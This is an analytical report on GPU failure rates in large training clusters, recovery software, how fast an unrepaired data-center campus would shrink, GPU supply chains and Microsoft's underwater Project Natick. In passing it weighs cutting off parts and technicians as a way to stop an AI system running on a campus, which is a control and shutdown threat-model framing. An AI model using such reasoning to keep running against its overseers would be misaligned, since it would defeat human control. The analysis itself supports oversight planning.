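Hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions in both runs, but the mix of hardware faults changed a lot. Faulty GPUs interrupted the Llama 3 run once per 143,000 GPU-hours and the later run once per 1.1 million. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement to fixes for particular faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. HBM became the top cause because its failures fell much less than the GPUs' own faults. It interrupted the Llama 3 run once per 295,000 GPU-hours and the later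 run once per 365,000.

Some of the new problems involved no physical damage. For example, a firmware bug prevented storage drives from saving new data. Automated systems found the affected servers and removed them from the job.

Finding the faulty server is hard because a fault on one machine makes thousands of others hang. Meta's software works out which GPUs are waiting for which others, and follows that chain back to the one that stopped first. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, the software identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

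ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had similar results. It reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

Meta (2025) says that working with partners and the rest of the industry cut its interruption rate about 50-fold after it began training large language models. A single "failure rate for GPUs" is misleading because the rate depends on how long the operator has had to find the weak machines and fix the software.

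### Faults that raise no alarm

A GPU can also keep running but give wrong answers, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which changing one bit in a stored number turns 3.141 into 3,248. In training, the wrong number can enter the gradients and spread the error to the rest of the job the next time GPUs exchange them.

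The 37 interruptions caused by wrong results in the 32,000-GPU run came from just seven servers. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Investigations like this took several hours to several days and often needed people, whereas most other faults did not.

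Google estimated that silent data corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two. The harm depends on the fault. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent GPU defects in 7,664 training runs and found that training usually tolerates rare errors, but that defects in certain critical circuits could ruin a run even when the errors were only moderately frequent.

Doing every calculation twice and comparing the answers can catch errors, but it would normally take far too much extra computing time. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, describes a way to reduce that time by using calculations that GPUs already repeat to save memory and running the rest when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. The method slowed training by 3% to 14% on up to 32 GPUs, but nobody has shown that the slowdown stays that small on 32,000.

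Other parts keep producing correct results but slow down, perhaps because they are too hot or an optical link is wearing out. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, call these *gray failures*. One bad link can slow the whole job for hours, and a count of interruptions doesn't include time lost to slowdowns. Lao and colleagues cite a study from Alibaba in which 60% of large training jobs were slowed by hardware, software or network problems, and took 35% longer on average.

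Weather has a milder effect. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

### Ten minutes to restart, 18 minutes between failures

Losing 3% to 5% of a job's time is tolerable, but Salpekar and colleagues found that the same approach no longer works well at about 100,000 GPUs. At that scale, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a restart takes up to 10 minutes. With a 10-minute restart, the job trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, an effective training time of 44%.

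Restarts take longer on bigger jobs because some of the work grows with the number of GPUs. Reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

Meta's solution is software that drops a failed group of servers and continues training on the others. The engineers divided 98,304 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own full copy of the model. After a GPU fails, its group replaces the bad server, restarts, and copies the model's current state from a healthy group while that group works on the next step. The returning group has no results for that step, so it sends gradients of zero. After the groups combine their gradients, all 12 copies match again.

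With this method, Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the whole job stalls for 3 minutes after each failure and runs with 11 of its 12 groups for another 7. That gives an effective training time of (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. (The formula in the paper has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The 80% figure is slightly high. In the test, the job stalled for about 3 minutes when the engineers shut down a group, and for another 100 seconds when the group came back. Counting both stalls lowers the figure to about 72%. Two flaws, one of them in software that smooths out sudden changes in power use, each added 45 seconds to the first stall. The engineers have fixed one flaw and found a solution to the other, and without either flaw the figure would be about 79%. They ran the full-sized test only once, briefly. In longer tests on 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing and restoring groups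 did no lasting damage to the model.

Google has also simulated how failures affect DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work mostly on their own. The simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes that each chip is interrupted once a year, almost ten times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU run.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
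| Everything stops after a failure | 72% | 27% |
| The job pauses, then continues without the failed chips | 88% | 58% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 88% |

These percentages are the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training. The top row is surprisingly high next to Meta's 44%, given that a job on 150,000 chips would be interrupted every three and a half minutes, because Google's simulation assumes the system can reorganize itself in tens of seconds. With Meta's 10-minute restart, the same job would be interrupted again before it finished restarting. Recovery time matters at least as much as the failure rate, and it depends mostly on software.

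It is unclear how widely developers use these methods. Salpekar and colleagues quote Google as saying its Gemini training already continues with fewer chips after a local failure. Lao and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they knew of no large-scale production system that used asynchronous training, in which GPUs don't wait for one another at every step.

### Where the 18 minutes comes from

The 18-minute figure seems inconsistent with Meta's results from the smaller run. At one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, a job on 98,304 GPUs would stop every 51 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, effective training time would be about 80%, even with the old method.

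A failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is one per 30,000 GPU-hours. The failure rate in an older Meta study was almost exactly the same. That study covered the company's research clusters, including one with 16,000 A100s, Nvidia's GPU generation before the H100. Lao and colleagues combined the study's failure rates with a restart time of 4.45 minutes and projected that a job on 128,000 GPUs would lose 31.79% of its training time. That loss implies a failure every 14 minutes, or about one per 30,000 GPU-hours.

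In describing Meta's planning for newer racks of 72 GPUs, Quirk and colleagues assume that each tray of two GPUs fails once every 20,000 hours and that each rack has a fault that takes it out entirely once every 10,000 hours. At those rates, the 1,024 racks in their example would have a failure about every 31 minutes.

| Case | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
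| Llama 3, measured | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| Later run, measured | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Planning figures for 72-GPU racks | 73,728 | 31 minutes | 38,000 |
| 100,000-GPU case | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| Projection from the research clusters | 131,072 | 14 minutes | 30,600 |

So the 18 minutes may be a projection from the older clusters rather than a measurement on 100,000 H100s. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate from their studies in one place and production data in another. According to a talk description from the engineering conference @Scale, Meta did pre-train Llama 4 on 100,000 GPUs, and effective training time fell significantly.

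If the figure is a measurement, it may be high because the machines were new. Epoch AI notes that hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period, because of manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes. Meta ran the 32,000-GPU job repeatedly, which gave it time to find and remove bad servers.

A job spread over several buildings also needs more network equipment. Ferrero and colleagues cite an estimate that if each link between a server and its network switch failed once in five years, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in under half an hour. But the 32,000-GPU run had only 36 interruptions from switches and cables. For those faults alone to explain the gap, they would have to be more than 30 times as common per GPU. A projection from older hardware or a cluster whose early faults were still being fixed seems a more likely explanation.

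Effective training time also depends on how quickly jobs recover from interruptions. Lao and colleagues report that on Meta's research clusters, it dropped to 60% for jobs on 8,192 GPUs, half as many as Llama 3 used. At the rate above, such a job would stop every 3.7 hours, so it lost about an hour and a half per interruption. Llama 3 lost less than 20 minutes each time.

### Epoch AI's case that failures won't limit scaling

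Epoch AI argues that hardware failures won't stop developers from training on ever larger clusters. Based on Llama 3's failure rate, it estimates that a job would need about 70 million GPUs, far more than any company has, before it spent all its time saving checkpoints. The estimate assumes that each save takes 2.5 seconds.

The limit would be even higher if the GPUs saved their checkpoints in one another's memory instead of on storage drives. Each GPU in the Llama 3 run had about 4 GB to save. Sending that to four other GPUs would take about a third of a second, which would raise the limit to about 560 million GPUs. After a failure, a spare server could copy the lost data from any of the four.

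A developer with that many GPUs would also train a bigger model, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation with a model that grows with the cluster. A larger cluster has more network connections for copying data, so the limit rises to at least 94 billion.

These limits leave out restart time, comparing the time between failures only with the time it takes to save a checkpoint. At Epoch AI's failure rate of one per 50,000 GPU-hours, a job on 300,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 10 minutes. If each restart took the 10 minutes that Meta measured, the job would make no progress. A job that restarts in full is therefore limited to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, not tens of millions.

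Still, Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right, since developers can change how jobs restart. Meta's method already avoids most of the delay at 98,304 GPUs. Lao and colleagues cut the pause to about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs by preparing spare servers while training continues. Both methods reduce the time lost to each failure, though not how often the hardware fails.

Epoch AI also calculates how many spare servers a job running on a million GPUs would need. The cluster would lose about 20 servers an hour, so if each took a day to replace, 480 spares would be enough, or less than 0.4% of the cluster. The operator would have to keep restocking the spares as they were used.

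### Smaller jobs and inference

An interruption rate measures how easily failures stop a large job, not how much computing capacity a campus loses. When one failed GPU stops a job running on 100,000, the other 99,999 still work and sit idle only because of how the developer set up the job.

Smaller jobs stop much less often. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs would run for about two days between interruptions, and a job on a single eight-GPU server for almost nine months. A campus running a hundred medium-sized jobs would have as many faults as one running a single giant job, but each fault would stop only 1% of the work.

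Failures disrupt inference even less. The GPUs are the same and fail in the same ways, as *LUMEN* (2026) points out, but they don't all have to work together. An operator typically runs many separate copies of a model, each on one server or a few. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a working service where software checks which copies are healthy and sends requests only to those. If a copy fails, another can answer the request.

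A fault can still stop a whole copy of a model. Large models often need several GPUs per copy, and Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *FailSafe* that losing one GPU can halt the others. Their software keeps an eight-GPU server answering requests with up to three of its GPUs not working.

Users whose requests were in progress may have to wait. As a model reads a long document, it stores intermediate results in the GPUs' memory, and a failure erases them. Rebuilding them for a million tokens can take 20 minutes with a 405-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, according to *GhostServe* (2026). The delay doesn't affect requests on other servers.

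Suppose a campus with 100,000 GPUs has failures at the worst of Meta's rates, one every 18 minutes or 80 a day, and each puts an eight-GPU server out of service for 24 hours, the average repair time in Meta's planning figures. About 80 of the campus's 12,500 servers would be down at any time. If the campus only answered requests, it would lose about 0.6% of its capacity, while a single training job that restarted in full after each failure would lose 56% of its time. An operator short of spares could therefore give up its largest training job and keep nearly all its working GPUs busy with other tasks.

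## Which failures need a technician, and how fast an unrepaired cluster shrinks

Many of the faults that stop a training job leave the GPUs working. Withholding parts or technicians shrinks a campus only through *permanent failures*, which keep hardware out of use until someone repairs or replaces it. Published records suggest that a cluster without repairs would lose half its servers in one to three years, although most of the GPUs in those servers would probably still work.

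### What software can fix

Nvidia's GPUs report faults as numbered codes, and each code indicates a remedy. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, lists the codes its engineers encountered. For some memory errors, restarting the program is enough. A fault in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, requires resetting the GPU. If the server loses its connection to a GPU, the whole server has to be rebooted.

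Software or an engineer in another city can do all of this. A technician has to visit only if the GPU still doesn't work. Some of those visits need no new parts, because reseating a card or cleaning an optical connector solves the problem.

*Leto* classifies failures differently, grouping GPUs that need a reset with those that need a technician. That makes sense for software meant to restart jobs quickly, but it doesn't show how often a technician has to visit.

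### Why restarts fixed 23% of failures in one study and 73% in another

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 training jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance's software tries simple remedies first, then slower ones if the job fails again.

| Remedy | Share of failures it resolved |
|---|---|
| Remove a server that live checks have flagged, then restart | 32.5% |
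| Restart on the same servers after tests find nothing wrong | 22.7% |
| Undo recent changes to the training code | 9.2% |
| Rerun parts of the job on groups of servers to find a hidden fault | 1.2% |

Other measures, such as removing servers after slower tests, presumably resolved the remaining third.

*Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a much higher figure for restarts. Using the example of a training job on 256 GPUs, it found that 73% of errors on Alibaba's cloud were temporary faults that a restart could usually fix. It also reports that hardware faults forced engineers to remove a server in 37% of cases. These shares add up to 110%, so either the categories overlap or one number is a misprint.

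The order in which remedies are tried probably explains much of the gap. ByteDance restarts a job on the same hardware only when it has not identified a suspect server. Many of the servers it removes might have worked after a restart, but checking first would leave thousands of other GPUs idle. The Alibaba figure covers every fault that a restart could fix.

The studies also count different errors. He and colleagues report one to seven failures a week in a typical group of 128 GPUs, or one per 3,100 to 21,500 GPU-hours. Llama 3's training had one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. Alibaba's customers probably ran into many small software and network problems that Meta's engineers had already fixed. Restarts often clear such problems.

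Neither figure measures how much hardware broke. When ByteDance can't tell which server has frozen a job, it removes a whole group, typically eight, of which only one or two are faulty. In one case, the software removed six servers, and several days of testing showed that two had defective GPUs. Some restarts must also have put faulty hardware back into use, because Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the machines that were producing wrong results without reporting an error.

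Repair tickets are somewhat closer to what a technician sees. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 41% of tickets were for hardware, 13% for the building or its environment, and 46% for software. Some hardware tickets are closed without a new part.

### About 2% of servers a month at IBM

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) gives a more useful number for estimating how fast a cluster would shrink. It covers two years of running Vela, an IBM cluster with thousands of A100 GPUs. Hardware failures crashed about 2% of Vela's servers each month on average, and as many as 5% in the worst case. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as 2% to 5% a month, which makes the worst case look like part of the normal range.

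The most common cause was the large circuit board that holds a server's eight GPUs. Less often, the NVLink system failed. In both cases IBM had to take the server out of the cluster, and the manufacturer usually did the repair. IBM's staff could replace a failed ordinary memory module themselves, so those servers returned to the cluster sooner.

The most frequent hardware problem was a slowdown in the connections between the GPUs and the rest of the server, but a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time. A bad power card once made a server run at about a third of its normal speed, which slowed a job on 768 GPUs to the same pace. IBM's 2% leaves out faults like this one, which needed a repair even though the server never crashed.

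ByteDance's records suggest a similar rate. During a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, its software resolved 128 incidents by removing servers it had identified as faulty. If each incident removed one of the job's 1,200 servers, the cluster lost 3.6% of them a month. Some of those servers probably later passed tests and returned to service, so the rate of permanent failures was likely lower.

### What people did by hand on a 504-GPU cluster

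Lablup's report follows a smaller cluster in South Korea from August to December 2025, while the startup Upstage used it to train a language model with 102 billion parameters. The cluster had 63 servers, each with eight B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. The training job needed 60 servers at once, which left three spares.

In 55 days of detailed measurements, engineers recorded 17 faults, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours. Five involved NVLink, two were memory errors, and two were GPUs that lost connection to their servers. The rest included unreachable servers and GPUs that ran too slowly.

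Few of these faults seem to have been permanent. Lablup could identify the exact server and time for ten GPU failures, which happened on only seven servers. One server failed on October 20, November 9 and November 29, so it must have returned to work twice. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes the same pattern in the Chinese phone maker's own cluster, where machines that had failed once tended to fail again even after repair.

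Lablup describes one GPU replacement in detail. The GPU's memory had been replacing worn rows with built-in spares, slowly at first, but within weeks the total passed 200. The GPU never reported an error code, but the server eventually stopped detecting it, and technicians replaced it on November 17. One replacement in 55 days would mean losing about 1.3% of the GPUs a year, but one case is far too little evidence to rely on.

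Engineers kept suspect servers out of the big job by giving them small jobs. Over 73 days and 224 attempts to run multi-server jobs, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Most of the frequently excluded servers were still running, and the engineers worried mainly that they were slow. No software measured the speed of each training step, so people noticed slow servers by comparing one training session with the next.

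Automatic restarts of the training job worked in four cases, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for the 17 cases that people handled. The gap may be partly because the automatic restarts succeeded on easier faults. The manual cases took up to 53 hours, partly because some failures happened at night or on weekends.

Eight of 12 series of automatic restarts never got training going again, mostly because of software or network problems that a restart couldn't solve. In one series, the restart failed 30 times in a row. In another, technicians had replaced some hardware but nobody had renewed the GPU licenses, so the management software blocked the repaired servers from joining the cluster. Restarts failed for hours because the job needed 60 servers and didn't have enough. A software supplier could therefore keep working hardware out of a cluster, at least until the operator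 changed the software.

Predicting GPU failures would give operators time to move a job or order a part, but it wouldn't prevent the failures. Lablup found no single measurement that reliably predicted them. Sun and colleagues did better with separate models for four types of GPU fault. Their models missed 20% to 67% of faults and gave a median warning of 17 to 36 hours for the ones they caught.

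### How fast a cluster would shrink

Suppose nobody repairs anything and a fraction *f* of the remaining servers fails each month. After *n* months,

share left = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At IBM's average of 2% a month, half the servers would be gone after 34 months. At 5%, it would take about 14 months.

Meta's training runs allow a second estimate, based on GPUs instead of servers. Faulty GPUs and HBM interrupted the Llama 3 run 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. If each interruption had destroyed a GPU, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its GPUs a year, and half of them in about seven and a half years. But because each server has eight GPUs, half the servers would have had at least one dead GPU within about 11 months.

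The later run that Salpekar and colleagues describe had far fewer of these faults for its size. The table gives results for both runs and for IBM's two rates.

| Assumption | Left after one year | Left after three years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's average, servers | 78% | 48% | 34 months |
| IBM's worst case, servers | 54% | 16% | 14 months |
| Llama 3, GPUs | 91% | 76% | 7.6 years |
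| Llama 3, servers with all eight GPUs working | 48% | 11% | 11 months |
| Meta's later run, GPUs | 97% | 91% | 22 years |
| Meta's later run, servers with all eight GPUs working | 78% | 47% | 33 months |

The estimate for servers in Meta's later run almost exactly matches IBM's average. This is partly luck, since IBM counted crashes from several kinds of hardware and the Meta estimate counts only GPUs and their memory. Still, both figures are about 2% of servers a month, despite the different GPUs and counting methods.

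A campus that had lost half its servers could still train the same model in roughly twice the time, or train a smaller one. Waiting for GPUs to break would be a very slow way to stop an AI system that needed only 1,000 of a campus's 100,000 GPUs. If the servers failed at 2% a month, enough of them would last for about 19 years. At 5% a month, they would last seven and a half years, though other equipment would probably fail first in either case.

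### Servers with seven good GPUs

The Llama 3 estimate is pessimistic in two ways. First, it counts every interruption caused by a GPU or its memory as a permanent failure, although some of those GPUs surely worked again after a reset. If half of them did, the times in the table would double, to about 15 years for the GPUs and 23 months for the servers.

Second, it counts a server as lost as soon as one GPU fails. When half the servers have at least one failed GPU, about 92% of the GPUs still work. If failures are independent, 36% of the servers would have exactly seven working GPUs, and almost all of the others would have six or more.

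Large training jobs normally use complete servers, but inference can run on servers with as few as five working GPUs, the minimum that Xu and colleagues' software needs. When half the servers had at least one dead GPU, 99.7% of all servers would still have five or more working.

Huawei uses a similar approach across many servers. Li and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek V3, a large language model running on 80 of Huawei's AI chips. When one chip fails, the software moves its work to the others and resumes in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart. The model contains many specialized parts called experts, and losing the only copy of some of them would normally damage it. But the researchers found that it lost very little accuracy with one in 32 experts missing, so the failed chip may never need to return to service.

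Technicians could also combine broken servers into working ones. On a campus with 12,500 servers and 100,000 GPUs that fail at the Llama 3 rate, about 6,000 servers would still have all their GPUs after a year without repairs. If technicians replaced failed GPUs with good ones from other broken servers, they could have about 11,400 complete servers without buying anything. This is harder than it sounds, since IBM left most repairs of its GPU boards to the manufacturer. It also wouldn't help much if the boards were failing.

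An embargo on parts would therefore work much more slowly at a campus with skilled technicians. If the technicians left too, every broken server would stay broken unless robots could repair it.

Some of the assumptions are too optimistic. The GPU estimates leave out failures in power supplies, storage and the network. Including network failures probably wouldn't change the estimates much. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba figures showing that 0.057% of the links between servers and their network switches failed each month. A server with eight such links would have about a 0.5% chance of losing one in a month, a quarter of IBM's rate for server crashes. About 0.05% of the switches had a critical error each month, and each such error can affect many servers at once.

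### How long the spares would last

Without repairs, an operator's spare servers would run out quickly. The table assumes that 2% of all servers, including the spares, fail each month.

| Cluster | Spare servers | Time until they run out |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Vela | About 10% of the cluster | 5 months |
| Lablup's 504 GPUs | 3 of 63 | 10 weeks |
| ByteDance's plan for a job on 1,024 servers | 4 | 6 days |

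ByteDance needs so few spare servers because its software starts preparing another as soon as a job takes one. The company therefore plans only for servers that fail at about the same time.

Some clusters may need more spares even with regular repairs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) examines two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more capacity to cover servers that are out of action, or a quarter of that extra capacity if GPU availability rose to 99.9%.

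An operator that expected an embargo could buy far more spares. To keep 100 servers running for five years at a failure rate of 2% a month, it would need about 120, assuming they don't deteriorate in storage. That would more than double the cost of the servers. If technicians could replace individual GPUs, the operator would need only about 45 spare GPUs for every 100 in use at the Llama 3 rate, or 16 at the rate of Meta's later run.

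Storing that many GPUs would be unusual in normal times, because they lose value as faster ones come out and a company that owns tens of thousands of them would rather use them. An operator that expected an embargo could get a similar result by running only part of its campus and keeping the rest as spares.

### How long GPUs last

All of these calculations assume a constant failure rate. In practice, electronics tend to fail less often for several years after the break-in period, then more often as they wear out. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Meta, describes this wear-out stage for processors past their rated life and notes that the manufacturer's help with diagnosing failures and updating firmware typically ends around the same time.

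The best long-term record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) analyzes more than 30,000 of its GPUs. Titan held only 18,688 at a time, so the laboratory must have installed more than 11,000 replacements. In the older batch, failures peaked when the GPUs were about three and a half years old.

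Titan's GPUs were much older designs than today's, and the newer batch failed in a different pattern, so a modern cluster may not have the same peak. But Titan shows that assuming a constant failure rate can be badly misleading. If GPUs failed at the Llama 3 rate for three and a half years and then at three times that rate, half would be gone in just under five years, instead of the seven and a half years expected at a constant rate.

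Little public data exists on how today's GPUs age, because most are only a few years old. The A100 came out in 2020, and *Leto*'s experiments still used clusters of them in 2026. Large cloud companies generally depreciate their servers over five or six years, which reflects how long they expect the machines to be worth running. An operator that couldn't buy new servers would have good reason to keep its old ones longer.

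Newer GPUs could also fail more often than IBM's A100s did. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which could account for most of the difference. Many of these errors don't require replacing the GPU, so the rate of permanent failures may have risen much less.

### Where a replacement GPU comes from

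Ordinary computer memory comes on removable modules, so IBM's staff could replace it themselves. HBM is in the same package as the processor. If its built-in spare cells can't fix a failure, the technician has to replace the whole GPU.

A permanent fault in a GPU's memory requires the same replacement part as one elsewhere in the GPU, so the dispute over which fails more often is less important. Cui found that memory on Delta was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, but in Meta's later run, HBM caused three times as many interruptions as faulty GPUs.

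Making that part takes several months and involves companies in several countries. A designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a chip factory, which builds the circuits on a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps. Another factory makes the HBM by stacking thin memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and a server manufacturer puts the finished GPUs on a board.

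| Step | Main companies | Alternatives for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPU design | Nvidia, followed by AMD | Another brand usually means new servers and changes to software |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign that could take years |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Another of the three, once the GPU designer has approved its memory |
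| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | ASE in Taiwan or Amkor in the United States, for some designs |
| Optical transceivers | InnoLight and Eoptolink in China, Coherent in the United States | Many other makers, since most transceivers follow common standards |

Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. But those machines last for many years, so if ASML stopped selling them, existing factories could keep making GPUs as long as they could maintain the machines they had.

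Memory and packaging have been the scarcest parts of the GPU supply chain. SK Hynix and Micron had both committed their 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory to customers before the year began. A shortage like this makes it hard to build a new campus, but keeping an existing one running takes far fewer GPUs. At the rates in Meta's two runs, a campus with 100,000 GPUs would need roughly 3,000 to 9,000 replacements a year, compared with the millions of GPUs Nvidia sells annually.

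The companies at the start of the supply chain also can't easily single out one campus. SK Hynix sells its high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia and doesn't control which building it ends up in. To keep that memory from a particular campus, it would have to stop supplying Nvidia, which would also affect thousands of other customers. Nvidia and the server manufacturers could more easily refuse one buyer, particularly because they do many of the repairs.

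Even then, the buyer could look for used GPUs or take some from another campus it owns. But a B200 doesn't plug into a board made for H100s, so once Nvidia stops making an older model, a campus that uses it depends on the remaining stock. Used GPUs will probably be plentiful for a while, as other companies replace theirs with newer models, but many will already have years of wear.

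## Running without technicians: Microsoft's Project Natick

A campus that could get neither parts nor technicians would have to run on the hardware it already had. Microsoft once deliberately ran a small data center that way. In June 2018 its engineers lowered a sealed steel cylinder holding 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and it stayed sealed until they raised it in July 2020. Very few of the servers failed, but none of the 864 contained a GPU.

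### A data center nobody could enter

Project Natick started with one rack, which spent 105 days off the California coast in 2015. The Orkney vessel was 12.2 meters long, about the size of a shipping container, and held 12 racks that drew 240 kW, according to Microsoft. A cable from shore carried electricity from the local grid and connected the servers to Microsoft's network.

Dry nitrogen filled the vessel in place of air. Fans moved it through the servers, and radiators on the backs of the racks passed the heat to seawater, which flowed back to the ocean. The design needed no chillers or fresh water.

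Ben Cutler, who led the project, called its approach a "fail-in-place model" in Data Center Knowledge's *Why Microsoft Thinks Underwater Data Centers May Cost Less* (2018). When a server broke, the operators took it offline and left it where it was. Repairing it would have meant raising the whole vessel, which took a full day and unusually calm seas. For later vessels, Cutler planned to leave the servers alone for about five years and then replace them all at once.

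According to Microsoft, people on land still monitored the servers, and a network team had to rework the link between the shore and the company's London site to keep the servers online until the retrieval.

### Six failures at sea, eight on land

Microsoft says the servers in the vessel failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, gives the counts behind that figure. The monthly rates below are each group's losses divided by the 25 months the vessel spent underwater.

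| | Seabed | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failures | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Average per month | 0.03% | 0.24% |

The BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* reported eight failures, not six, among 855 servers, and Hellard's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reported eight among 864. Six is more likely to be right. Eight failures at sea would make the land rate only about six times as high, and a reporter could easily have used the control group's eight by mistake. Microsoft may have left nine of the 864 servers out of the comparison, but including them would barely change the result.

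Fourteen failures are very few to base a ratio on, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence range of roughly 3 to 24 for the true ratio. If four land servers had broken instead of eight, the headline figure would have been one-quarter.

Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. If all 990 servers had been equally likely to fail, the small land group would have had eight or more of the 14 failures less than once in 5,000 tries. This calculation assumes that each server failed independently, but the land servers shared a couple of racks, so one faulty power supply or careless repair might have broken several of them.

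About 2% of IBM's GPU servers on land crashed each month, more than eight times the failure rate of Natick's land group. The two companies may have counted failures differently, but switching from ordinary servers to GPU servers may raise the failure rate by about the same factor that sinking the servers lowered it.

### Nitrogen, cold and nobody in the room

Microsoft listed several things that wear out servers on land. Oxygen and humidity corrode metal contacts until a connection becomes unreliable. Temperature swings make the materials in a circuit board expand and shrink by different amounts, which strains the joints between them. Technicians replacing one part also bump others.

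The Natick team thought the nitrogen and the absence of people mattered most. DCD reports that Microsoft also credited the steady temperature outside the vessel. After the retrieval, the team sent failed servers to Microsoft's headquarters for analysis, but the project page, *Project Natick*, still gives only the one-eighth figure and doesn't identify the cause.

The comparison couldn't settle that question, because the vessel differed from an ordinary data center in all of these ways at once. It is also unclear what the control group was. DCD describes racks in a normal data center, next to machines running Microsoft's cloud service, while Data Center Knowledge reported in 2018 that the team had built a land version of the capsule as a control. A sealed capsule on land would have isolated the effect of the sea, which a comparison with ordinary racks can't separate from the effects of the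 other differences. DCD's account came later and gives the number of servers, so it probably better describes the comparison behind the published ratio.

To separate the effect of nitrogen from the effect of keeping people out, Microsoft would have needed at least two more groups of servers, one in a locked room with ordinary air and one in a nitrogen-filled room that technicians could enter. The distinction matters to anyone hoping to stop a campus by withdrawing its technicians. If most of Natick's advantage came from keeping people out, the remaining servers would fail somewhat less often after the technicians left.

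There is independent evidence that repairs cause some failures. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research paper, explains that a technician who moves fiber cables to reach a part can disrupt traffic on the cables he touches, and that vibration can permanently damage nearby hardware. The paper doesn't report how common this is.

### What the vessel couldn't test

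Natick's racks drew about 20 kW each, a seventh of what the AI racks at Abilene draw. Cutler said the cooling system could handle dense racks of GPUs, but he never tried it with them. Many GPU and HBM faults start inside a sealed chip package, where nitrogen and careful handling probably help less than they do with an exposed connector.

The servers also had no liquid running over their chips. A sealed hall of modern liquid-cooled AI servers would have to run for years without a coolant leak or a filter change.

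Natick also did not run a large synchronous training job. More than 18 groups inside Microsoft used the servers, and in 2020 the company donated some computing time on them to Folding at Home. That project divides medical simulations into pieces that separate computers can work on, so a failed server delays only its own piece.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, looked at whether a government could hide a training run on 100,000 H100s underwater. They estimate that the run would need about 150 MW, which would take 625 vessels with the same power as Natick's. Power and cooling seem manageable to them, but the network is a much bigger obstacle because technicians in a GPU cluster regularly unplug and reseat transceivers and clean dust off the ends of fibers. Removing oxygen may prevent corrosion, but it doesn't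 prevent optical faults.

They conclude that only a rich state could do it, by installing many spare links and accepting high costs and long delays. Part of their evidence is the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, but that figure overstates the need for technicians. Only 35 came from network switches and cables, about one every day and a half, and some of those may have needed only a restart. If each of the 35 had permanently removed a server, the cluster would have lost about 12% of its servers in a year at that rate.

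### Why Microsoft stopped

In 2024 Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data center division, told DCD that she wasn't building undersea data centers anywhere. "My team worked on it, and it worked," she said. She explained only that the company had become more focused. Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers* notes that Microsoft disclosed little about its reasons.

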